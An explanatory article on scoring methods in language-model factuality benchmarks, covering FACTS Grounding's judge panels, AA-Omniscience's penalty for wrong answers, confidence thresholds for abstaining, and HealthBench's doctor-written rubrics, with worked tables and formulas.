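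This filter is lenient. The judges saw only the request and the two answers, because their verdicts matched human labels less well when they also saw the document. They could therefore notice that an answer was vague, but couldn't check which important facts it had left out. Judging by the published error rates from a test on 450 answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about 37% of the ineligible ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro 26% and GPT-4o 19%. Since all three had to agree, the filter can't have caught more than 19%. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to remove only the worst answers and keep the benchmark focused on support from the document.

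The stage therefore had a small effect on the original results. The table shows the five best of the nine models, all now outdated.

| | Before disqualification | After disqualification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% | −2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.0% | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% | −2.8 |
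| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% | −1.0 |

Jacovi and colleagues put the reduction at 1% to 5%, but the average scores of the nine models fell by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. Only the top two models changed rank, swapping places. They were less than a point apart before and after the reduction, with a margin of error of nearly two points, so the swap may be due to chance.

### The grounding stage

An eligible answer passes if it is "grounded", meaning the prompt supports every statement that needs support. The prompt includes the user's request as well as the document, so a statement that repeats something the user wrote counts as supported.

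Two of the three original judges are instructed to give each sentence one of four labels. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the labels with a two-sentence document: "Apples are red fruits. Bananas are yellow fruits."

| Sentence in the answer | Label | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apples are red. | Supported | None |
| Bananas are green. | Contradictory | Fails the answer |
| Bananas are cheaper than apples. | Unsupported | Fails the answer |
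| Enjoy your fruit! | Needs no support | None |

For a "supported" label, the judge has to quote an excerpt that backs up the full sentence. If the evidence isn't indisputable, the sentence counts as unsupported. The scores are then:

Score from one judge = number of eligible, fully grounded answers ÷ number of all answers

Final score = average of the judges' scores

A score of 80% therefore means that about 80% of the answers passed. Each of the others could contain a single unsupported statement or be entirely invented. This rule is harsh, but someone who finds one invented sentence in a legal summary would probably want to check the rest. The rule also makes the score sensitive to small errors by the judge, since wrongly rejecting a single sentence fails a long answer.

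### Choosing the judges

The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team tested seven prompts with each judge on 402 answers that people had labelled. Some prompts asked for a single verdict on the whole answer, while others had the judge check it sentence by sentence or in smaller pieces.

Jacovi and colleagues used macro-F1 to choose the best prompt because accuracy was misleading. People had judged 87% of the answers to be grounded, so a judge could agree with them most of the time while missing nearly all the ungrounded answers. With one prompt, GPT-4o judged 98% of the ungrounded answers to be grounded and still agreed with people 84% of the time. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding grounded answers and one for finding ungrounded answers. GPT-4o's macro-F1 was only 47 with that prompt, compared with 70 with its best one.

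All three judges performed best when prompted to check answers sentence by sentence. Gemini and GPT-4o did best with the four-label prompt, and Claude with a simpler one that asks only whether each sentence is accurate or inaccurate. Even with these prompts, GPT-4o passed 32% of the ungrounded answers, Claude 45% and Gemini 56%.

Averaging several judges' scores reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. Jacovi and colleagues found that the models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. On the public tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first when it was the judge, third when Gemini was and fourth when GPT-4o was. Averaging also evens out differences in strictness. For example, GPT-4o gave every model a lower score than Gemini did.

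### Version 2

In December 2025, FACTS Grounding became one of four tests in a larger suite. The other three cover questions about images, questions that a model answers from memory, and questions that require a web search. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) says that Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, now holds the private tasks and runs the tests. *Evals*, Google DeepMind's list of its benchmarks, describes the suite's grounding test as a replacement for the original.

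In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the same tasks but replaced the three original judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly revised the prompt. They chose this combination by macro-F1 on 320 new answers, of which people had judged 252 to be grounded and 68 ungrounded. The counts in the table were calculated from their published percentages. The old judges used the old prompt, and the new judges used the revised one.

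| Judge | Ungrounded answers passed (of 68) | Grounded answers failed (of 252) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 58 | 3 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 48 | 29 | 59.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 49 | 54 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 35 | 42 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 22 | 69 | 65.2 |

The new judges catch more ungrounded answers, but they also reject more good ones than two of the three old judges did. People passed 79% of these answers. The old judges passed 86% on average and the new ones 70%, so scores went from about seven points too high to about eight too low. A model can therefore score much lower on version 2 without being any worse. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash is listed at 85.3% in *FACTS Grounding* on the tracking site LLM Stats, apparently for version 1, while Cheng and colleagues report 69.9% on version 2.

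Their results from December 2025 are the latest grounding scores that Google has published for a range of models. This is a selection from the 15 models:

| | Grounding score, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

The margins of error are between two and three and a half points, so the models in second, third and fourth place are too close to rank. The second- and third-place models are also the two judges. Cheng and colleagues don't report how much the new judges overrate their own answers, and because there are only two judges, any such bias affects half of the score.

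Newer models didn't always score higher on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average over the four tests but scored five points lower on grounding than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5. All of these models are now old, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists later Gemini models up to Gemini 4 Argon. Some later results leave out the separate grounding score. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, a model card from March 2026, gives an average of 40.6% over all four tests, which can't be compared with the scores in the table.

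### True but absent from the document

Researchers disagree about whether an answer should fail because of a statement that is true but isn't in the document. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that the criteria for hallucination differ between tasks.

On the strict view, a reader should be able to trace every statement to the source. What the model learned in training may be wrong or out of date, and a reader who asked what a contract says can't easily tell which sentences came from the contract. Strictness also simplifies judging, because the judge only has to compare the answer with the source, without checking whether each statement is true.

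Recent instructions for human and automatic graders often reflect this view but allow some inference. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) applies it to descriptions of photographs. It counts "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the picture shows an ordinary tropical beach, even if the picture was taken there. "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. The grading prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) allows paraphrases and reasonable inferences from several parts of a document, but not claims that go beyond it.

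The argument for leniency is that readers often want some background. A summary that correctly explains an abbreviation is more useful than one that leaves it unexplained, and it seems odd to give it the same mark as a summary with an invented figure. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates "benign" hallucinations from unwanted ones. A benign hallucination is clearly missing from the source, but general knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or even welcome it.

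The distinction can change how models rank. Bao and colleagues had people label summaries from ten models and counted the share with at least one hallucination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest share. When they also counted benign and questionable hallucinations, its share rose to 84% and it fell to joint seventh. In about a fifth of its summaries, the worst hallucination was benign. These percentages are much higher than they would be for ordinary summaries, because the researchers chose passages on which automatic detectors disagreed.

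Leniency is difficult because someone has to decide which unsupported statements are harmless. Bao and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement score of 0.75 on the clear cases, where 1 is perfect agreement. The score fell to 0.58 when benign additions were grouped with faithful summaries and questionable ones were treated as a third category. Most of the annotators were experts in detecting hallucinations, so an automatic judge would probably have difficulty making this distinction too.

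The FACTS suite grades answers to questions about images more leniently. An answer must include the essential facts from a checklist and must not contradict the checklist, the image or common knowledge. It can include other true statements, but the grading is still all-or-nothing. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a description of a mural covers all four essential facts but fails because it places the artist's name on the mural in white letters, when the name is in black letters below it.

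For documents, FACTS Grounding uses the strict definition. An answer fails if a single statement that "bears information" has no support in the prompt, even if the statement is true. Judged against the leaflet, Answer A to the houseplant question would pass, while Answer B would fail even if its only fault were the correct remark about roots growing out of the pot. The rule is at least consistent with the task, since every model is told to use only the document, and adding a true fact from memory breaks that instruction.

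Greetings, opinions, questions and disclaimers need no support, and the four-label prompt lets the judge use outside knowledge if it is "truly trivial". A judge might therefore accept the remark that plants need water, but Jacovi and colleagues don't define where trivial knowledge ends. Claude's prompt in version 1 didn't include the exception for trivial knowledge, so the same remark could pass with two judges and fail with the third.

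## AA-Omniscience: points taken off for wrong answers but not for abstaining

Suppose someone asks only how long to wait before feeding a repotted plant. The leaflet's answer, "six weeks", is too short to split into statements, but the grader still has to score "I don't know". Plain accuracy gives an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, while FActScore leaves abstentions out of the calculation. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and minus one for a wrong answer. On this question, Answer A, which doesn't mention feeding, would get 0, and Answer B, which recommends feeding in the same week, would get −1.

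### From exam marking to SimpleQA

Teachers have long used rules like this. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applies marking schemes from education to language models, cites a complaint from 1936 that plain right-or-wrong marking encourages students to guess. Negative marking removes the benefit of blind guessing. On a question with n options, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1/(n − 1) and a blank earns 0. With four options the penalty is 1/3, so a blind guess earns 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 on average.

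In a test of 31 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, negative marking ranked the models much as accuracy did. Much of this similarity is probably because the models rarely abstained on the two easier benchmarks. If no model ever abstains, the score depends only on accuracy, so both methods produce the same ranking.

Another scheme from education lets the test-taker choose the stakes:

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong |
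|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 |
| Medium | +2 | −2 |
| High | +3 | −6 |

A student who is less than 67% sure does best to choose "low", and "high" pays only above 80%.

Benchmarks for language models later adopted similar scales. CRAG, which Meta researchers introduced in 2024 for RAG systems, gives 1 for a perfect answer, 0.5 for a useful one with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released the same year, has 4,326 short factual questions, such as when the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. Its grader labels each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". These labels let evaluators score errors and abstentions differently, but many people report only SimpleQA accuracy, contrary to its authors' intentions, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,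 2026).

### The questions and the four labels

The SimpleQA paper had also suggested an average score with a penalty for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adopted the idea and set the penalty at one point. Its benchmark began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A program running GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Because GPT-5 wrote the questions, their wording may suit OpenAI's models slightly better than others.

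Models answer from memory, without a search engine or other tools. The instructions ask for just the answer and tell the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong. They don't mention the size of the penalty.

Gemini 2.5 Flash compares each answer with the reference. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human grading better than the three other models they tried. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

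| Answer | Label | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct | 1 |
| "25" | Partly correct | 0 |
| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Incorrect | −1 |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value" | Not attempted | 0 |

The boundaries between labels are sometimes awkward. In the grader's instructions, "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28, because it gives too much detail. An answer of "1.5" for software version 1.5.0 is incorrect and loses a point. An admission of ignorance followed by two candidate answers, one of them right, counts as no attempt and gets 0.

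### The net score and the hallucination rate

The main result, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index and the current version calls the net score, is:

Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

It runs from −100, when every answer is wrong, to 100, when every answer is correct. A score of 0 means that the model gave as many wrong answers as correct ones, or that it abstained every time. The benchmark also reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a hallucination rate:

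Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator contains only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. A hallucination rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. To find the share of all questions that it answered wrongly, multiply the rate by the share in the denominator, which is 1 − accuracy:

Share of wrong answers = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

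Net score = 100 × (accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy))

These are four of the 36 models in the November 2025 results, with the missing figures calculated from the formulas:

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
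| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

GPT-5 tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy but scored below Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered less than half as many questions correctly and abstained far more often. Only three models scored above zero, the score a program would get by replying "I don't know" to every question.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, though even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could take off half a point for a wrong answer instead of a whole one. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0, ahead of one that always abstained.

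### Low hallucination rates in late 2026

The current version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed "saturated" questions, which had become too easy to separate the models, so most scores fell even though the models hadn't changed. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The leading models had reached these scores in different ways:

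| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | 22% | 46 |

Fable had the highest accuracy of any model, but when it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining. (Its hallucination rate and Carbon's accuracy follow from the published figures.) Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was no higher than 46, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. It usually abstained rather than give a wrong answer, but it answered fewer questions correctly than the leaders.

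A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In June 2026 the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about one billion parameters. The next two lowest rates were 12% and 13%. MiniCPM5-1B almost never gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, and the easiest way to achieve that is to decline to answer nearly every question. A model with this rate that answered 5% of the questions correctly would have a net score of about 4.

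The hallucination rate can also make a more accurate model look worse than a less accurate one. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstains. A model that answers 10 correctly, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 45 has a rate of 50%, although it gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Someone choosing a model should therefore look at the share of wrong answers alongside the hallucination rate.

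### Separate weights in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis combines AA-Omniscience with eight other tests in an overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 doesn't use the net score for this. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate, 1 − hallucination rate, a weight of 5%:

Points in the Index = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

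A likely reason is that the net score combines how much a model knows with how well it avoids guessing, and guessing affects the score less as accuracy rises. Cutting the hallucination rate from 60% to 40% raises the net score by 16 points if accuracy is 20%, but by only 4 if accuracy is 80%. With separate weights, the same cut always adds one point to the Index. Avoiding guesses is also useful in itself. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate may suit work with a search tool, since it can look up what it doesn't know.

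The separate weights give a lot of credit for abstaining. A model that abstained on every question would score 5 of the 15 available points, while Fable's results in the table come to about 8.4 points and Carbon's to about 10.3.

They can even lower a model's score for a correct answer. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and abstains on 10. It earns 6.8 + 5 × (1 − 22/32) = 8.36 points. If it replaced one abstention with a correct answer, it would earn 6.9 + 5 × (1 − 22/31) = 8.35. The extra correct answer shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate, and the higher rate lowers the score slightly more than the higher accuracy raises it. The net score doesn't have this problem, because a correct answer always adds a point.

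### How large the penalty should be

A penalty implies a minimum level of confidence. Let p be the probability that a model's answer is correct, and let a wrong answer cost k points. Answering then earns, on average:

Expected score = p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if p is greater than (1 − p) × k. Rearranging gives:

Answer only if p > k ÷ (k + 1)

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, solve the same equation for the penalty:

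k = t ÷ (1 − t)

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 |

AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 therefore rewards answering whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. That may suit a quiz but would be reckless for a question about a drug dose. Plain accuracy has a penalty of 0 and a threshold of 0, so any guess is worthwhile. Negative marking on a four-option question has a threshold of 1/4, so a student who can rule out one option should guess among the rest.

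The penalty rises steeply as the confidence threshold nears certainty, and it is easy to set wrongly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed stating the threshold and the penalty in the question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) points out that the earlier paper's preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%. A penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile from 67% confidence.

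A grader can create the same incentive without negative numbers by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, a model should again answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiments because they found it easier to understand.

### The argument that benchmarks reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, published a revised version of their argument in *Nature* in April 2026. The argument starts with the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word. The model can learn grammar from its patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the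 model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the training data contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to abstain on those questions. But if a benchmark gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average and an abstention scores 0. Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

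Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and only a little. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA. The net scores in the last column use a penalty of 1:

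| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −5 |

o4-mini wins on accuracy, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini came out ahead, with 21.8% correct to o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the table came from its caution and not from knowing less.

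They then tested whether scoring by accuracy would discourage developers from adopting a simple safeguard. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table shows the average score per question without and with the safeguard, both when the question contained no scoring rule and when it did.

| | Accuracy, no rule | Penalty of 1, no rule | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
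|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a stated rule, the safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, it improves every model's score. Kalai and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should state their scoring rule in the question, which they call an "open rubric", since the safeguard then improves the score whatever the penalty. The gains in the "accuracy, rule stated" column don't show that abstaining can improve accuracy, because the rule there forbade abstaining and the researchers replaced the safeguard with one in which the model picked the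 better of its two answers.

One reply to the wider argument is that better knowledge and web search will leave models little to guess about. Kalai and colleagues answer that some questions will always be unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. Another reply is that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that behaves well with a stated threshold might still guess in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues accept this as an advantage of questions without a stated threshold. They also accept that no single penalty suits every case, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

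It is unclear how much benchmarks drive guessing in the first place. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues themselves note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, so developers evidently have reasons besides benchmark scores to reduce errors. The experiment shows that a scoring rule can change which safeguard looks better, but it doesn't measure how much developers' choices depend on benchmark scores or whether new rules would produce more reliable models.

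### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

An open rubric works only if models act on it. In the SimpleQA experiment, Kalai and colleagues also stated thresholds of 75% and 90%, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at both thresholds they would still have scored higher by abstaining every time.

Smaller models may not follow the threshold at all. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from two trivia sets. The prompt gave the value of an abstention and instructed the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below the threshold. In some runs, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

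| | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one line about the format had a huge effect, while raising the threshold had almost none. Without the line, abstention fell slightly as the threshold rose. On average, a model declined to answer 13.5% of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which is inconsistent if its confidence stayed the same. Other changes of wording also mattered. At 75%, telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, with no threshold, produced 55% abstentions.

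The models might have been unable to judge their own confidence, so Moon supplied a confidence level. The prompt showed a model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, such as 70%, then asked whether to submit it. A model following the rule would submit that answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. Some larger models did better on this test, but they also barely changed how often they abstained when they answered questions themselves.

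Moon also had a program, rather than the model, decide whether to answer. The program had the model estimate how likely its answer was to be true, adjusted that estimate using questions with known answers, and gave the answer only if the adjusted estimate exceeded the threshold. At a 50% threshold, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, for a net score of about 18. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% and scored about 5. However, the method needs suitable questions for the adjustment. When Moon worked out the adjustment on one set of trivia and applied it to the other, the score at a 75% threshold could fall below that of always abstaining.

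Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, used questions on which abstaining was always right. They took 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions, removed the correct option from each and let the model choose one of the others or abstain. They told the model in the prompt that it would get 4 points for a correct choice, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong choice. To rule out poor mathematics as the cause of wrong choices, they looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly every time when the correct option was included.

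On those questions, Claude Sonnet 5 still chose a wrong option 19% of the time and GPT-5 did so 10% of the time. For six other models, Kim and Jung varied the penalty and the instructions. These are the shares of wrong choices for three of them:

| | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 1, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10% | 9% | 10% | 31% |
| GPT-5-mini | 13% | 13% | 13% | 24% |
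| GPT-4.1-nano | 47% | 46% | 46% | 76% |

The first three columns include an instruction to abstain if none of the options is valid. Removing that instruction made far more difference than quadrupling the penalty, but the penalties were all small compared with the reward of 4. If the reward stayed the same throughout, the confidence needed to make a choice worthwhile rose only from 11% to 33%. A model that had solved the problem and noticed that its solution wasn't among the options should have abstained at any of these penalties, so the errors seem to come more from failing to notice this than from how models weigh risks.

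Moon's study and Kim and Jung's study used different questions and models but had similar results: wording has a stronger effect than the size of the penalty. However, Moon's models are small, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. A high abstention rate under a stated rule is weak evidence that a model is following the rule, unless the rate also changes with the threshold.

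### Retrieval products with a penalty of 4

A grader can also apply a penalty without telling the system, to measure how it behaves in ordinary use. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, did this with three commercial RAG products. The three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, three times. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4, so answering was a better choice than abstaining only above 80% confidence. Three language models from different companies graded the answers without knowing which product had written them, and all three agreed 98.9% of the time.

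The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions, which Do Rosario and colleagues kept as "canaries". A product that relies on its documents should decline to answer them, so any answer to a canary lost 4 points, even if it was true.

| | Correct | Abstained | Canaries answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98% | 0.793 |
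| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 17% | 0.767 |

Gemini had the highest overall accuracy but came second to OpenAI under scoring that deducted 4 points per error. The products were almost equally accurate on the questions they answered, at 97% to 98%. For comparison, GPT-5.4 without any documents got 29% of the questions right and scored −1.93.

The canary rule accounts for much of the difference between OpenAI and Gemini. Gemini gave true answers to canaries 33 times, and each answer lost 4 points instead of gaining 1. If those answers had counted as correct, Gemini would have scored 0.848 and OpenAI 0.872, which would have cut OpenAI's lead from 0.069 to 0.024. Even the 0.069 lead narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance.

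Do Rosario and colleagues also recalculated the scores with penalties of 1, 2 and 9. OpenAI stayed first each time. CustomGPT.ai overtook Gemini only with a penalty of 9, scoring 0.645 to Gemini's 0.588, and this too depends on the canary rule. If true answers to canaries counted as correct, Gemini would lead CustomGPT.ai by about 0.70 to 0.67.

Should true answers to canaries count against a product? FACTS Grounding raises the same question about statements missing from the document. The products also had different instructions. OpenAI's product and Gemini were told to decline when the documents had no answer, but CustomGPT.ai wasn't, because its software had no place for that instruction. It still abstained most often. According to do Rosario and colleagues, Gemini's habit of answering will probably do more harm with private documents, such as contracts or medical records, because the model's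 memory won't contain the right answer. Their questions were all about public facts, so they couldn't test this.

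## HealthBench: doctors' criteria with positive and negative points

AA-Omniscience deducts one point for every wrong answer, whether the error is in a software version or a drug dose. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, doctors decide how many points each error loses. The benchmark consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and the system being tested writes the next reply. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer gains points for meeting a positive criterion, such as telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and loses points for meeting a negative one, such as recommending a drug that the patient can't safely take.

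The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, and 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on the benchmark. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, 39% of the criteria assess completeness, 33% accuracy and 16% awareness of context, which includes asking for missing information. The rest assess communication and following instructions.

### From criteria to a score

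The grader is a language model. It reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, decides whether the answer meets that criterion, and then does the same for the next one. There are no half marks. The score for the answer is:

Score = points for all criteria met, positive and negative ÷ total of the positive points available

Inspect Evals illustrates this with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The example is probably made up, since its labels aren't HealthBench's own, but the scoring works the same way.

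| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 | Yes |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 | Yes |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | Yes |
| Recommends asking a health professional about the dose | 4 | Yes |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | No |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 | No |

The answer earns all 22 positive points and scores 1.0. If it had ignored her fear of needles, it would have scored 16/22 = 0.73. If it had met all four positive criteria but made something up, it would have scored 14/22 = 0.64. An answer that met only the two negative criteria would score −10/22 = −0.45.

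For the houseplant question, a gardener might weight each of the leaflet's five essential points at 5 and each of the three useful ones at 2, for a maximum score of 31. A negative criterion could take off 6 for advice to feed the plant within six weeks. Answer A would then score 20/31 = 0.65 and Answer B (25 + 4 − 6)/31 = 0.74. If the gardener took off 10 for the feeding advice instead, Answer B would score 0.61 and rank below Answer A. The remarks about roots and clay pots wouldn't affect the score, because no criterion mentions them. That is fair for the remark about roots, which is true but would fail the whole answer under FACTS Grounding. However, it also means that an answer loses nothing for the false remark about clay pots.

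Single answers can score below zero, so a benchmark's overall score can depend on when it "clips" scores, or replaces negative values with 0. Inspect Evals clips only the average over all the conversations, so two answers with scores of −0.4 and 0.6 average 0.1. LiveMedBench, a similar medical benchmark, clips each answer's score before averaging, which would give the same two answers an average of 0.3 (formula in *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini, 2026). LiveMedBench therefore counts a harmful answer with a negative score the same as a useless one with a score of 0.

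### Agreement between the grader and doctors

HealthBench tests the grader itself on more than 60,000 cases. Each case has a conversation, an answer, a criterion and the verdicts of several doctors on whether the answer meets the criterion. The majority verdict counts as correct, so if three of four doctors say that an answer explains how insulin works, the grader should mark that criterion as met. The grader's score is a macro-F1, the same measure Google used to choose the judges for FACTS Grounding.

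OpenAI grades HealthBench with GPT-4.1, which had the best results as a grader in the original work, as Farrow, Li and colleagues note in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). Inspect Evals tried three small models on the test, found no statistically significant difference between them, and kept the outdated GPT-4o-mini as its default. But GPT-4o-mini doesn't reproduce the scores in OpenAI's paper:

| | OpenAI's paper | GPT-4o-mini as grader |
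|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| o3 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The six models, all now old, stay in the same order, but the difference between the best and worst scores shrinks by about a third. Some of the differences from the paper could be due to chance, since the last four models answered only 250 of the conversations, or to the Gemini version being newer than the paper's. The results differ more from the paper's on HealthBench Consensus, a smaller version limited to 34 behaviours that doctors strongly agreed were important. On that version, o1's error rate was 8% in the paper and 20% with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Reports of HealthBench scores should therefore name the grader.

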